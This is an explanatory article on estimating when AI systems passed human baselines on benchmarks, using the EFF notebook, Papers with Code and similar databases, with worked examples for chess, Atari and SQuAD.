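# Public databases of AI performance against human baselines, and how to date crossings from them

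## What is needed to date an AI system's passage through the human range

A benchmark is a fixed test, usually a dataset with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Since 2017 several organisations have kept public databases of benchmark results, and some of these also include human scores on the same tests. A reader can use the AI and human scores to estimate when AI reached a human level at a task, and how long it took to get from the level of a weak human performer to that of a strong one.

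The time AI takes to cross the human range varies widely between tasks. AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of AI progress, has estimated it for several. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives three years for naming the objects in photographs, while its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than thirty years for the board game. These estimates depend on scores with known dates and on a choice of which people count as weak and which as strong.

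### An invented example

Suppose a natural history museum publishes a benchmark in which a system must name the species in each of 1,000 bird photographs. The metric (the number the benchmark reports) is accuracy, the share of photographs that the system names correctly. Seven teams publish results.

| System | Date | Accuracy | Best score to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2012 | 41% | 41% |
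| B | June 2013 | 55% | 55% |
| C | February 2014 | 52% | 55% |
| D | September 2014 | 66% | 66% |
| E | May 2016 | 79% | 79% |
| F | January 2017 | 84% | 84% |
| G | November 2018 | 91% | 91% |

The state of the art on a given date is the best score any AI system had reached by then. The dated sequence of record scores (41, 55, 66, 79, 84 and 91%) is the benchmark's state-of-the-art history. System C is not included because System B had scored higher eight months earlier.

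The museum has also tested people. Untrained visitors name 60% of the birds on average, and experienced birdwatchers name 90%. Either figure can serve as a human baseline, the score of some person or group that AI has to reach. The span from 60% to 90% is the human range.

A crossing date is the date on which the best AI score first equals or passes a human baseline. With *s* for a system's score and *d* for its date, the crossing date of a baseline *h* is

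*t(h)* = the earliest *d* for which *s* ≥ *h*.

For the visitors, *t*(60%) is September 2014, when system D scored 66%. For the birdwatchers, *t*(90%) is November 2018, when system G scored 91%. The traversal time is the difference between them, *t*(90%) − *t*(60%), or four years and two months. (If the metric is an error rate, lower scores are better and the inequality turns round.)

That answer looks more exact than it is, because more than a year separates some of the records, and a team may have reached 60% in between without anyone entering the result. If 55% was the best score anywhere in June 2013, and 84% the best in January 2017, then AI passed the visitors between June 2013 and September 2014, and the birdwatchers between January 2017 and November 2018. Passing through the human range could have taken from about two years and four months to about five years and five months.

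Without the visitors' score, November 2018 would still be the crossing date for birdwatchers, but we could not calculate a traversal time because nothing would mark where the human range begins. Counting from the first AI result instead would give six years and eight months. That is the time from the first attempt to expert level, and it depends on when researchers happened to take up the task.

Rescaling the scores doesn't bring back the lower level. Many charts normalise scores, often with human level at 100%, so that different benchmarks fit on one pair of axes. In Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index report, the main comparison chart plots each year's best model as a percentage of a single human baseline for each benchmark. With the birdwatchers as the baseline, a chart like that would show system D at 73% (66 divided by 90). It would not show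 that system D had already overtaken an untrained person, whose 60% would become 67%.

Both human levels also have to be on the same scale as the AI scores. If the visitors had taken a multiple-choice version of the test, their 60% couldn't be compared with the score of a system that must produce the name unaided. Go already has a scale for human players, with ratings from 30 kyu for a beginner to 9 dan professional. Few benchmarks do, so people compiling databases have to find or create the human levels themselves. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* places several groups of people on one scale for technical and scientific skills. It gives crossing dates of late 2022 for average humans, early 2024 for skilled generalists and 2025 for domain experts, with the caveat that human baseline data are sparse.

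### What a usable record holds

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a common format for AI evaluation results, and have collected more than 200,000 results in it. Their format has fields for many details that matter little for dating. A record that can support a crossing date needs at least these:

- The exact test and metric. Tests have versions and subsets, and one metric name can cover several calculations. Perplexity, for instance, measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Batzner and colleagues show the model Llama-2-7B with a perplexity of 5.47 per token (a word or piece of a word) and 8.79 per word, from the same total error on the same text.
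- The score, in its original units and with a margin of error if there is one. System G beat the birdwatchers by one percentage point. On 1,000 photographs the standard error of its score is about 0.9 points, so a different thousand birds might easily have put the crossing off until the next system came along.
- The date, and what it refers to. A single result can have a contest date, a first preprint, a formal publication and, for a commercial model, a release date. If system D won a contest in September 2014 and its paper came out in June 2015, a compiler who uses the publication date for D alone cuts nine months off the traversal time. A constant lag does less damage: it shifts both crossing dates equally and cancels out of the difference.
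- The source. This means a link to the paper or leaderboard (a public table that ranks systems by score) where the number first appeared, and a note of whether the system's developer or an outsider ran the test.
- The test conditions. Researchers have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap came from different testing software. For any human baseline that falls between those numbers, the software decides whether the model has crossed it.
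- Who the humans were, how many of them took part, and under what conditions.

Details about the human participants are often missing. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) reviewed 101 reports of benchmarks that pair questions with images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. The paper's own experiment suggests how much missing details can matter. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. *Position* (Wei, Paskov et al., 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from many kinds of test and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented for a sound comparison with AI. Some reporting standards now cover these details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires reports on AI tests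 in chemistry and biology to give the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions of the test.

### The four databases

Four public sources hold scores for many benchmarks over time, though none of them has every item on that list for every test.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, launched its AI Progress Measurement project in 2017 because, it said, there was no good single place to look up the state of the art. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) is the resulting notebook, a web page that combines text, data and code. It merged several older collections, including Rodrigo Benenson's tables of computer-vision results, the Swedish Computer Chess Association's history of chess programs, Gabriel Synnaeve's list of speech-recognition scores and Katja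 Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*.

Papers with Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code, started in 2018, according to DevClass. It added more than 500 leaderboards early the next year, according to Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019), and joined Facebook's AI division that December. The documentation for its data format, *sota extractor*, lists the EFF notebook among its imported sources, along with NLP-progress, a hand-compiled set of language results. A score that appears in both Papers with Code and the EFF notebook may therefore have a single origin, in which case the match does not confirm the score. The site closed in July 2025, though Coursera notes that its data remain public. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a revival at a new address, which had about 3,000 results a week after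 its launch.

The AI Index is a broad yearly report on AI, and benchmark scores are only part of it. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) produces it under a steering committee of academics and industry experts, and has tracked the field since 2017, according to *Inside the AI Index* (Stanford HAI, 2026). Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, opened its benchmarking hub in November 2024. It rebuilt the hub three months later, according to *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (Epoch AI, 2025).

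| | EFF notebook | Papers with Code | Stanford AI Index | Epoch AI hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Electronic Frontier Foundation | Its founders; from December 2019 Facebook, now Meta | Stanford HAI | Epoch AI |
| Years active | 2017 | 2018 to 2025 | 2017 to the present | November 2024 to the present |
| Unit recorded | One algorithm's score on one metric at one time | One model's scores on one dataset, with the paper they came from | The year's best score as a percentage of a human baseline | One model's result on one benchmark |
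| How entries are made | Hand entry, automatic copying from other sites, public edits | Community entries and imports from other collections | An editorial team compiles a yearly report | Epoch's own test runs, plus scores from leaderboards and primary sources |
| Human scores | For some tests | No separate field in the format | One baseline per benchmark in the comparison chart | Not among the fields that Epoch AI describes |
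| Present status | Archived, with no updates since 2017 | Original site closed, data still public; separate revival since May 2026 | Ninth edition out in April 2026 | In operation |

### Completeness and consistency

Anyone who takes a crossing date from one of these sources needs to establish whether the source is complete and consistent.

A source is incomplete if it lacks tests, dates or human figures. A missing AI score can make a crossing look later than it was, but never earlier, because the crossing date is the earliest qualifying date in the record. The effect on the traversal time depends on which crossing is delayed. Without system D's score, the lower crossing would move to May 2016 and the traversal time would shrink to two and a half years. Without system G's score, the upper crossing would move to the date of the next qualifying result, and the traversal time would grow. Missing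 tests are harder to allow for. Epoch AI combines scores from its hub into a general index of AI capability, but according to its *Included benchmarks*, the 59 benchmarks behind that index span only the years since 2023. They therefore provide little information about tasks where AI passed people a decade ago.

Consistency means that all the scores in a series were measured in the same way. Inconsistent measurement can make a crossing date too early or too late. If system D's team had allowed five guesses per photograph while every other team allowed one, its 66% would put the lower crossing too early. Series of record scores are especially vulnerable because they keep only the highest score. An inflated score stays the record until a sound score matches it, whereas a score that is too low is left out. Stanford HAI cites cases in which outside testers got lower scores from a model than its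 developer had reported.

Dates can also be inconsistent, within a database or between databases. EFF's contributors were supposed to date each result by the earliest version of the paper to include it. Papers with Code stored the paper's publication date, where it had one. The AI Index chart plots results by calendar year, so a crossing date read from it could be off by most of a year, and a traversal time by up to nearly a year in either direction. Epoch AI links each result to the model's release date, which may be long before anyone ran the test.

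## Using the EFF's 2017 notebook of AI progress

The EFF notebook is most useful for the years up to the summer of 2017. It has dated scores for games, image recognition, speech and language, including a chess series that begins in 1984. EFF also marked many of the tests as solved or not solved. The scores are easier to reuse than these verdicts because the printed tables leave out the human figures behind them.

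### Who built it, and why

Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser built the notebook at EFF, with contributions from four other people. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (2017), Eckersley and Nasser credit the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy with supporting the project. The money probably came from a $199,000 grant for Eckersley to lead preliminary work on policy questions about AI progress. Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) gives the award date as November 2016.

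EFF launched the notebook in June 2017. Eckersley's launch note, which ran in Slashdot's *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, described it as a pilot, and Davis (2017), in *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers*, passed on EFF's request for contributions from people working in AI. EFF created the notebook partly to learn which kinds of AI it would soon have to deal with in law, politics and safety. By September, it was using the notebook as evidence, telling a House of Lords committee in *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Eckersley, Gillula and Williams, 2017) that the data showed "rapid advances on a very wide range of problems".

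EFF took much of its data from eight existing collections. Besides the vision, chess, speech and *Six Domains* collections, it used a list of progress measurements by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, Sarah Constantin's *Performance Trends in AI*, a survey of visual question answering by Qi Wu and colleagues, and Eric Yuan's comparison of reading-comprehension datasets. EFF filled gaps in these with scores from research papers.

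Eckersley and Nasser hoped that a coalition of organisations would eventually keep the notebook going. They said datasets were missing because there were "a tiny number of us" for a large task. The updates stopped before the end of 2017, so the notebook can't date any crossing after that year.

### Problems, metrics and measurements

EFF arranged its data in three levels. A problem is an ability, such as image classification, and it can contain narrower problems, such as detecting pedestrians. A metric is one way of measuring progress on a problem, usually with a particular dataset. A measurement is a single dated score. EFF uses "metric" to cover both a benchmark and the quantity measured on it, so a benchmark with two scoring rules counts as two metrics.

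A version of the notebook from late August 2017 or soon after has 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements, by Eckersley and Nasser's count. Of the metrics, 61 were solved. No metric existed for 34 of the 57 problems, including learning from a single example and exploring safely. EFF listed these on purpose, to show where the field needed tests. The archived version on EFF's site is slightly later and adds a test of New York fourth-grade science questions, so its totals may differ slightly.

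Some of the tags on the problems refer to human ability:

- "agi", for artificial general intelligence, means that most capable people can do the task. EFF put it on 27 problems.
- "super" means that the very best people, or human organisations, can do it. Two problems have this tag.
- "verysuper" means that no person or organisation can do it yet. No problem in the August version has this tag.

These tags have no scores attached, so we can't use them as the lower and upper ends of a human range. We can't date a crossing just from knowing that most capable people can recognise objects in photographs, because we also need the percentage they would get right on a given set of photographs.

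### What "solved" meant

The scores are entered in a different part of the notebook. EFF could give each metric a target, such as human-level performance, which the graphs showed as a line. A metric counted as solved if an AI system reached its target.

For example, the notebook has two metrics for bAbI, a Facebook test made up of 20 kinds of simple reasoning question. Systems train on 10,000 examples of each kind for one metric and 1,000 for the other. EFF's code sets the same target for both. EFF called the 10,000-example metric solved, with a best score of 99.7%, and the 1,000-example metric not solved, with a best score of 93.6%. The target must therefore be above 93.6% and no higher than 99.7%. On the 10,000-example metric, one system scored 96.2% on 5 January 2016 and another scored 99.7% on 9 December. The crossing date could be either of those days or one in between, depending on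 the target.

For a few metrics, EFF discussed human performance in the accompanying text. It put human performance at 99% for picking out instrumental tracks from a music collection, because some tracks are known to be confusing. That reason supports a figure below 100%, but EFF cited no test of listeners that produced 99%. The best system scored 82.5%, so the task would still count as not solved even if the human figure were fairly far off.

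The verdict on text compression depends much more on the choice of human baseline. The score is the number of bits a system needs to encode each character of English, so lower is better. EFF quoted Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that people need between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The best system in the notebook had reached 1.313 by October 2016, just above the upper figure, and EFF listed the metric as not solved. But EFF noted that later estimates depend on the text and are sometimes much higher than 1.3. If people needed 1.5 bits for the text in this test, AI had already passed them in July 2015, when a system scored 1.47. Shannon's two numbers are the lower and upper bounds of an estimate, so they can't be used as a range from strong to weak human readers.

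Each metric in the notebook has only one target, so even when that target is sound, calculating a traversal time requires a second human score from another source.

### The list of verdicts

The notebook ends with a list of all its metrics, each with "SOLVED", "not solved" or a question mark beside it. Sorting the August list by subject gives these totals:

| Subject | Solved | Not solved | Question mark | Total |
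|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Atari games | 46 | 12 | 0 | 58 |
| Other games | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Vision | 4 | 3 | 20 | 27 |
| Speech recognition | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Language | 1 | 9 | 7 | 17 |
| Everything else | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| **All metrics** | **61** | **27** | **41** | **129** |

Atari games make up 45% of the metrics and 75% of the solved ones. Researchers usually tested an algorithm on dozens of these games at once, so one good algorithm could change many entries to "solved". The overall share of solved metrics, 47%, mostly reflects Atari results. Without those games, it is 15 out of 71, or 21%.

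Three of those 15 solved metrics have no scores. They concern methods for training on private data and for reducing bias in predictions, and EFF's code just declares them solved. The other 12 are chess, Go, the 10,000-example version of bAbI, four image-recognition tests (including ImageNet) and five speech tests. The number of solved metrics is therefore a poor measure of how much of human ability AI had matched by 2017. It doesn't refute what EFF told the House of Lords, since a field can advance quickly on tests it hasn't solved, and the tables for vision and speech show large gains.

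The list has no key, but a question mark probably means that a metric has no target and EFF hasn't declared it solved by hand. Missing scores don't explain the mark. CIFAR-100, a test of small photographs in 100 categories, has 35 scores and a question mark, while DAQUAR, a set of questions about photographs, has no table of scores and is marked as not solved. The mark doesn't mean that EFF was undecided, either. One metric requires a single system that can solve every other solved problem in the notebook, and the list shows a question mark for it even though EFF's code enters it as unsolved.

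That would account for the odd case of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which a system answers questions about passages from Wikipedia. SQuAD came with a published human score, yet both of its metrics have question marks. One metric counts exact matches with a reference answer, and the other, F1, gives credit for overlapping words. EFF had apparently not entered the human score. The archived version supports this reading, because the code for its SQuAD chart sets a colour for what appears to be a target line on each metric, and the August code does not.

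A series marked with a question mark can therefore still be useful. At least 20 of the 41 metrics marked this way have a table of scores, and anyone with a suitable human baseline can look for a crossing in them. For metrics with verdicts, users can look for the target in the graph or the data file, progress.json. EFF's export script copies every property of a metric into that file, so it should include any target. Users still have to find out which people the target represents.

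### How far to trust the dates

EFF sensibly asked contributors to date a preprint's result by the earliest version that contains it. If a later version improves on the result, the contributor should enter the original score with its original date, or enter both scores if each is interesting or close to the record. Eckersley and Nasser admitted that they had not checked this carefully for roughly the first 100 measurements. They explained that a link to a numbered version of a preprint means someone has checked which version first had the result, while entries whose links lack a version number may need checking.

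One hundred entries out of 1,636 is only 6%, but the tables contain other unreliable dates. All 17 results from before 2010 for MNIST, a test of handwritten digits, fall on 1 July of their year. In nine of the ten speech tables, every result falls on the 23rd of a month. These are almost certainly placeholders, used when EFF knew the year or month of a result but not the day. A date of 1 July could be wrong by six months in either direction, and a traversal time between two such dates could be wrong by a year. Eckersley and Nasser also kept a table that converted conference and journal names into dates. Conference dates conflict with the rule for preprints, because a paper can circulate for months before the conference.

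Merging the collections seems to have created duplicates. The table for Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, lists the same paper on the Deep Speech system twice, dated 7 December and 23 December 2014, with a 12.6% error rate both times. Such duplicates are harmless if the user takes the earlier date and that date is right.

Two SQuAD systems, DCN+ and RMR, are dated five days apart in August 2017 and have identical scores of 77.678 for exact matches and 84.888 for F1. Two other SQuAD systems also share a pair of scores. Different programs could tie on one metric, but a tie on both suggests that someone copied a row and forgot to change the numbers. The August scores are the highest in the table, so a user would want to check them before using them to date a crossing.

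The tables also mix records with ordinary results. EFF mainly asked for scores at or near the state of the art but welcomed others, so the last row is often not the best. For CIFAR-10, a ten-category relative of CIFAR-100, the highest score is 96.53%, from February 2015, and all 25 later rows are lower. A user has to filter out such rows to recover the state-of-the-art history.

### Dating a crossing in chess

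Chess should be the notebook's best case, because people and programs both have Elo ratings. An Elo rating is calculated from a player's results against other rated players, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player will win. The notebook's chess table runs from a home chess computer rated 1631 in 1984 to the program Stockfish, rated 3393 in February 2017. Many casual players are weaker than the 1984 computer, so AI had passed them before the table begins.

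Of the 38 rows, 32 come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, via Wikipedia, and record the top program at the end of each year except 1994. At least four later rows come from another list, CCRL 40/40. The remaining early row is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. EFF gave it a rating of 2725, plus or minus 25, citing an answer on Quora, a public question-and-answer site. Six games are far too few to fix a rating that precisely.

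EFF marked chess as solved, but the table doesn't print the human target. The verdict implies only that the target was no higher than 3393, a rating no person has come near. The crossing date depends heavily on which human level we choose, and for some levels it also depends on whether we accept the Deep Blue row:

| Human level | Rating | Crossing date with Deep Blue | Crossing date without Deep Blue |
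|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 2200 | End of 1993 | End of 1993 |
| International master | 2400 | May 1997 | End of 1997 |
| Grandmaster | 2500 | May 1997 | End of 1999 |
| Strong grandmaster | 2600 | May 1997 | End of 2000 |
| Bobby Fischer's highest rating | 2785 | End of 2003 | End of 2003 |
| Kasparov's highest rating | 2851 | May 2006 | May 2006 |
| Magnus Carlsen's rating in May 2014 | 2882 | May 2006 | May 2006 |

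Leaving out Deep Blue delays the grandmaster crossing by more than two and a half years and lengthens the time from master to grandmaster from three years and four months to six years. The effect is largest for a target just below Deep Blue's rating. With a target of 2725, the crossing falls in May 1997 if Deep Blue is included and at the end of 2002 if it is not, a difference of more than five and a half years.

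Whether to include Deep Blue depends on the question, because it was a purpose-built machine and the Swedish list covers programs on ordinary computers. Someone who wants to know when any machine could play at grandmaster level has to include it and should also look for its predecessors, which have no rows. It should be left out when dating the first grandmaster-level program that could run on a home computer.

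With Kasparov's best rating as the baseline, AI doesn't cross until May 2006 in the table, which is hard to accept because he lost to Deep Blue nine years earlier. The ratings of people and programs come from separate pools of games, and an Elo rating has a clear meaning only within its own pool. A gap of 100 points between a program on the Swedish list and a person on the international list may reflect how the two lists were set up. For the top of the human range, matches between people and machines are better evidence than comparing ratings.

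Joining the two computer lists causes a similar but smaller problem. The program Rybka 4 is rated 3269 on the CCRL list in August 2010, and its multiprocessor version is rated 3216 on the Swedish list at the end of 2011. Different hardware may explain some of the gap. Ratings also drift within the Swedish list, where Deep Rybka 3, on the same computer, went from 3238 to 3232 and then 3227 in three successive years.

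Taking both ends of a traversal from one list is safer. On the Swedish list, the time from master level to Carlsen's 2882 is 13 years, from the end of 1993 to the end of 2006. Each crossing could have happened at any point in its year, so the true time on that list could be about 12 to 14 years.

### Atari scores from two kinds of start

The Atari tables have many more entries than the chess table, and a less obvious fault. Each table records the points that AI systems scored in one game for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Researchers used two procedures to keep a system from playing exactly the same game every time. In the procedure that EFF labels "noop", the game opens normally, but the system does nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30. In "hs", the system starts from a position that an expert human reached while playing.

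EFF put both kinds of score in the same table. The dueling network, a game-playing system from November 2015, has a score from each kind of start, and the difference between them is sometimes enormous:

| Game | Dueling network, noop | Dueling network, hs | Best noop score | Best hs score | EFF's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 4,461 | 1,487 | 4,461 | 1,487 | Not solved |
| Amidar | 2,355 | 173 | 2,355 | 284 | Solved |
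| Assault | 4,621 | 3,995 | 11,477 | 14,498 | Solved |
| Zaxxon | 12,944 | 10,164 | 14,402 | 24,622 | Solved |

In Amidar the same system scored almost 14 times as many points from a noop start as from an hs start. If a person had scored 1,000 points, AI would have passed them in November 2015 with noop scores, but the best hs score was still 284 in the summer of 2017. Noop scores don't always give the earlier date. In Zaxxon a baseline of 20,000 points has a crossing date of April 2016 with hs scores and none with noop scores.

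Like the chess tables, the Atari tables show no human scores, but readers can infer limits on them from whether EFF marked a game as solved. EFF's target for Alien must have been above 4,461 points, and its target for Amidar no higher than about 2,355. If the Amidar target was above 740, the best score in the table without a noop label, then the game counts as solved only because of noop results. EFF wrote that AI agents played "most but not all of these games better than humans", which fits its 46 solved games out of 58. That summary is reliable only to the extent that the humans and the agents started the games from the same positions.

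The total of 58 games is one too high because the list includes the same game twice, as "Pit Fall" and "Pitfall!", and marks both as not solved. Counting it once would leave 57 games, 46 of them solved. Anyone tracing that game's record should combine the two series.

The dates are also inconsistent. A method called prioritised replay first appears in the Alien table in January 2016, but a system that combines it with the dueling network is dated December 2015, and that system's paper cites the prioritised replay paper. The method must have been public before the combination, so the January date probably belongs to a revised version of the paper. The error is at least a month, which matters little for a crossing that takes years but could change the order of two records in such a fast-moving field.

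Dating an Atari crossing from the notebook involves splitting each table by starting condition and using a human score from the same condition. The four oldest systems in the tables, from 2012 to July 2015, have no label for starting condition, so that information has to come from their original papers.

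## Recovering past records from Papers with Code

Papers with Code is the most complete public source of AI records from about 2013 to 2025. It ran for about seven years and covered thousands of benchmarks, compared with the EFF notebook's 129 metrics. AI Impacts used its ImageNet leaderboard to date a crossing, and the AI Index has taken scores from the site. The site has closed, but anyone can still download its leaderboards and use them to rebuild a benchmark's state-of-the-art history. This takes care because the site missed many record results, and contributors often entered the same benchmark or metric under several names.

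### How results reached the site

A Papers with Code leaderboard ranked systems on one combination of task, dataset and metric, such as image classification on ImageNet by accuracy. The public could edit the site, and *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of contributors at several thousand. In a blog post that Coursera cites, Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, counted more than 1,500 leaderboards.

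Entering results by hand was slow and led to mistakes. In April 2020, four months after the site joined Facebook, Stojnic and others published a program to help. Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020), in *AxCell*, describe how it gets results out of a paper:

1. It extracts the tables from the paper's source files and discards those that don't contain results.
2. It labels each cell as a dataset, a metric, a system that the paper introduces, a system from earlier work, or something else.
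3. For each number, it collects clues from the row and column headings, the caption, passages that mention the table, the abstract and the rest of the text.
4. It uses these clues to estimate which existing leaderboard the number belongs to.
5. It drops doubtful matches and systems from earlier work, then keeps only the paper's best result for each leaderboard.

Kardas and colleagues tested AxCell on 516 papers from which people had already entered 2,802 results. An extracted result counted as correct only if the task, dataset, metric and score were all right. Of the results AxCell extracted, 37.4% were correct, and it found 23.2% of the results that people had entered. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 28.7%. For every 1,000 results in such papers, it would find about 232 and add almost 400 wrong ones. AxCell still did much better than an earlier program on a different set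 of papers about language, with an F1 score of 25.8% compared with 7.5%.

AxCell made too many errors to fill in the leaderboards alone, so the site used it to assist contributors. A contributor pointed to a number in a paper, and AxCell suggested five leaderboards for it. In tests on speech recognition and image segmentation papers whose tables people had already labelled, the right leaderboard was among the five for 72% to 97% of results, depending on the subject and the list of search terms.

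AxCell can't extract results from papers without source files, results reported outside tables, or results for leaderboards that don't exist yet, so these are likely to be missing. It also drops scores quoted from earlier work, so an old system stays out of the record if nobody processes its original paper, even if dozens of later papers quote its score. This filter probably also removes human scores, since people are not a system that the paper introduces.

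### The closure and the surviving data

Most detailed accounts of the closure come from Codesota, a site intended to replace Papers with Code. Codesota's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* gives the date as 24 or 25 July, based on when users noticed. Coursera also gives July 2025, so the month is well supported, but the exact day is less certain. A post on the CSPaper forum reported that the address had started redirecting to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that the Papers with Code team had published no notice. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) said that by 2026 the address led to a list of popular papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Another commenter, who said he had handled the acquisition for Facebook and then managed the team, wrote that the company had "let the original community resource rot".

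The closure ended public editing and took down the searchable leaderboards and the programming interface that let other software look up scores. Codesota's *The Papers with Code API, and what replaced it* (2026) describes several possible substitutes for the interface but no single replacement.

The data survived because the site had been giving them away. While it was running, it regenerated five public files every day, according to Papers with Code (2019), under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit and on the same terms. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* has copies of all five:

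| File | Approximate number of rows | Use in dating a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tables | 2,250 | Contains the scores |
| Datasets | 15,000 | Helps to identify a test and its versions |
| Papers with abstracts | 576,000 | Helps to check titles and dates |
| Links between papers and code | 300,000 | Little |
| Methods | 8,730 | Little |

The evaluation tables look small because each row is probably a whole task, with all its datasets and scores. Papers With Code 2, which hosts a copy of the archive, lists 406 benchmarks under *Question Answering* alone.

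Codesota directs readers to the old Papers with Code GitHub repository for the last snapshot. But in April 2025 that repository was only about three kilobytes and consisted of links to files on Papers with Code's own server, so the Hugging Face copy is a safer place to start.

An older copy of the site's data can help check whether someone later changed an entry. Blagec and colleagues turned the data into the Intelligence Task Ontology, a database that sorts AI tasks and metrics into a hierarchy. Two experts spent several months cleaning it by hand. Its first version has 26,495 results on 3,633 datasets, from 7,649 papers published between 2000 and August 2021.

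### Where the human scores are

The archive has no separate field for human scores. *sota extractor* documents a format in which a task contains datasets, and a dataset can contain smaller datasets and a results table. Each row of the table has a model name, the scores, the paper's title, link and date, and links to code and trained models. *Evaluation Table Models*, part of Papers with Code's API documentation, lists a few more fields for each result, but none for human performance.

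Some contributors entered people as if they were AI models. Papers With Code 2 lists seven leaderboards with a "model" named *Human benchmark*, all from one 2022 paper on understanding Russian. Two of them, CheGeKa and MultiQ, test question answering, and people scored 64.5% on CheGeKa. Papers With Code 2 matches only the exact name, so finding every human row would require searching the archive for other labels, such as "human performance" or "annotators". The search should cover model names and not paper titles, because a title can mention humans when the score belongs to a program, as with one in the SQuAD data about teaching machines to read "like human".

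Papers With Code 2 marks the human score as the state of the art on six of the seven leaderboards, so a script that looks for the highest score would record the human score as the best AI result and miss any AI record below it. The human rows need to come out of the AI series, and can then serve as possible baselines.

For most leaderboards, someone compiling records will have to find the human score elsewhere, often in the paper that introduced the benchmark. *Winoground* (Thrush, 2022) gives human scores for a test of matching pictures with captions. Paid online workers scored 89.5% for choosing the right caption, 88.5% for choosing the right picture and 85.5% for getting everything right in a set. VinVL, one of the AI models tested, scored 37.75%, 17.75% and 14.5% on the same three measures.

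### Rebuilding a state-of-the-art history

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Find every leaderboard for the benchmark. This involves searching all the tasks and the smaller datasets inside larger ones, under every likely spelling. The question-answering list has separate entries for "StoryCloze" and "Story Cloze", and five for SQuAD, the test with questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of these are different versions of SQuAD, so a compiler shouldn't merge them all.
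2. Choose a metric and combine its different names. SQuAD1.1, for example, has one column called "EM" and another called "Exact Match", which are the same thing.
3. Remove the human rows.
4. Sort the remaining rows by paper date and keep each one that beats everything before it.

If row *i* has score *s*ᵢ and date *d*ᵢ, it is a record when

*s*ᵢ > max { *s*ⱼ : *d*ⱼ < *d*ᵢ }.

If several rows share a date, only the best can be a record. For an error rate, lower is better, so the inequality reverses and a minimum replaces the maximum.

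A record score depends on the task as well as the dataset. On the SQuAD1.1 development set (the public questions that researchers use for their own testing), the best exact-match score for ordinary question answering is 90.06%. The best score on Papers With Code 2's *Open-Domain Question Answering on SQuAD1.1 dev*, which uses the same dataset and metric, is 59.3%. Open-domain systems have to find the relevant passage themselves, while ordinary systems receive it with the question.

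Combining the metric names can take a lot of work. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) found 812 metric names in the site's data for June 2020, including 63 for the F1 score. They reduced the list to 187 metrics but couldn't assign 271 of the names, such as "All" and "Test", to any metric. Some contributors had entered the name of a dataset instead of a metric. In such cases, the only remedy is to check the original paper.

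They also found that 77.2% of the datasets had results for only one metric. If the available human score uses a different metric, the archive has no result to compare it with, although the original papers may report scores that contributors didn't enter.

Whether higher or lower scores are better on each metric also needs checking. The site's API had a field for marking metrics on which lower is better, but the documented format of the data files has no such field. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found 87 metrics that seemed to run in opposite directions on different leaderboards because of faulty data, and 662 that were consistent.

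### A worked example with SQuAD

The successor site OpenCodePapers has a full table for the SQuAD1.1 development set, *question answering on squad11 dev*, which lists 55 results, 50 of them with an exact-match score. The procedure gives ten records. One of them, for a system called R.M-Reader, is suspicious, so the table below also shows the history without it.

| Paper date | System | Exact match | Record with all rows | Record without R.M-Reader |
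|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2016 | Match-LSTM | 64.1% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 November 2016 | RASOR | 66.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 November 2016 | BIDAF | 67.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 March 2017 | SEDT-LSTM | 67.89% | Yes | Yes |
| 14 March 2017 | FastQAExt | 70.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 24 April 2017 | Ruminating Reader | 70.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 8 May 2017 | R.M-Reader | 78.9% | Yes | Left out |
| 1 July 2017 | R-NET | 71.1% | No | Yes |
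| 1 August 2017 | DCN with CoVe | 71.3% | No | Yes |
| 8 September 2017 | SRU | 71.4% | No | Yes |
| 28 October 2017 | PhaseCond | 72.1% | No | Yes |
| 31 October 2017 | DCN+ | 74.5% | No | Yes |
| 16 November 2017 | FusionNet | 75.3% | No | Yes |
| 10 December 2017 | SAN | 76.235% | No | Yes |
| 10 September 2018 | KAR | 76.7% | No | Yes |
| 11 October 2018 | BERT, combined models | 86.2% | Yes | Yes |
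| 19 June 2019 | XLNet | 89.7% | Yes | Yes |
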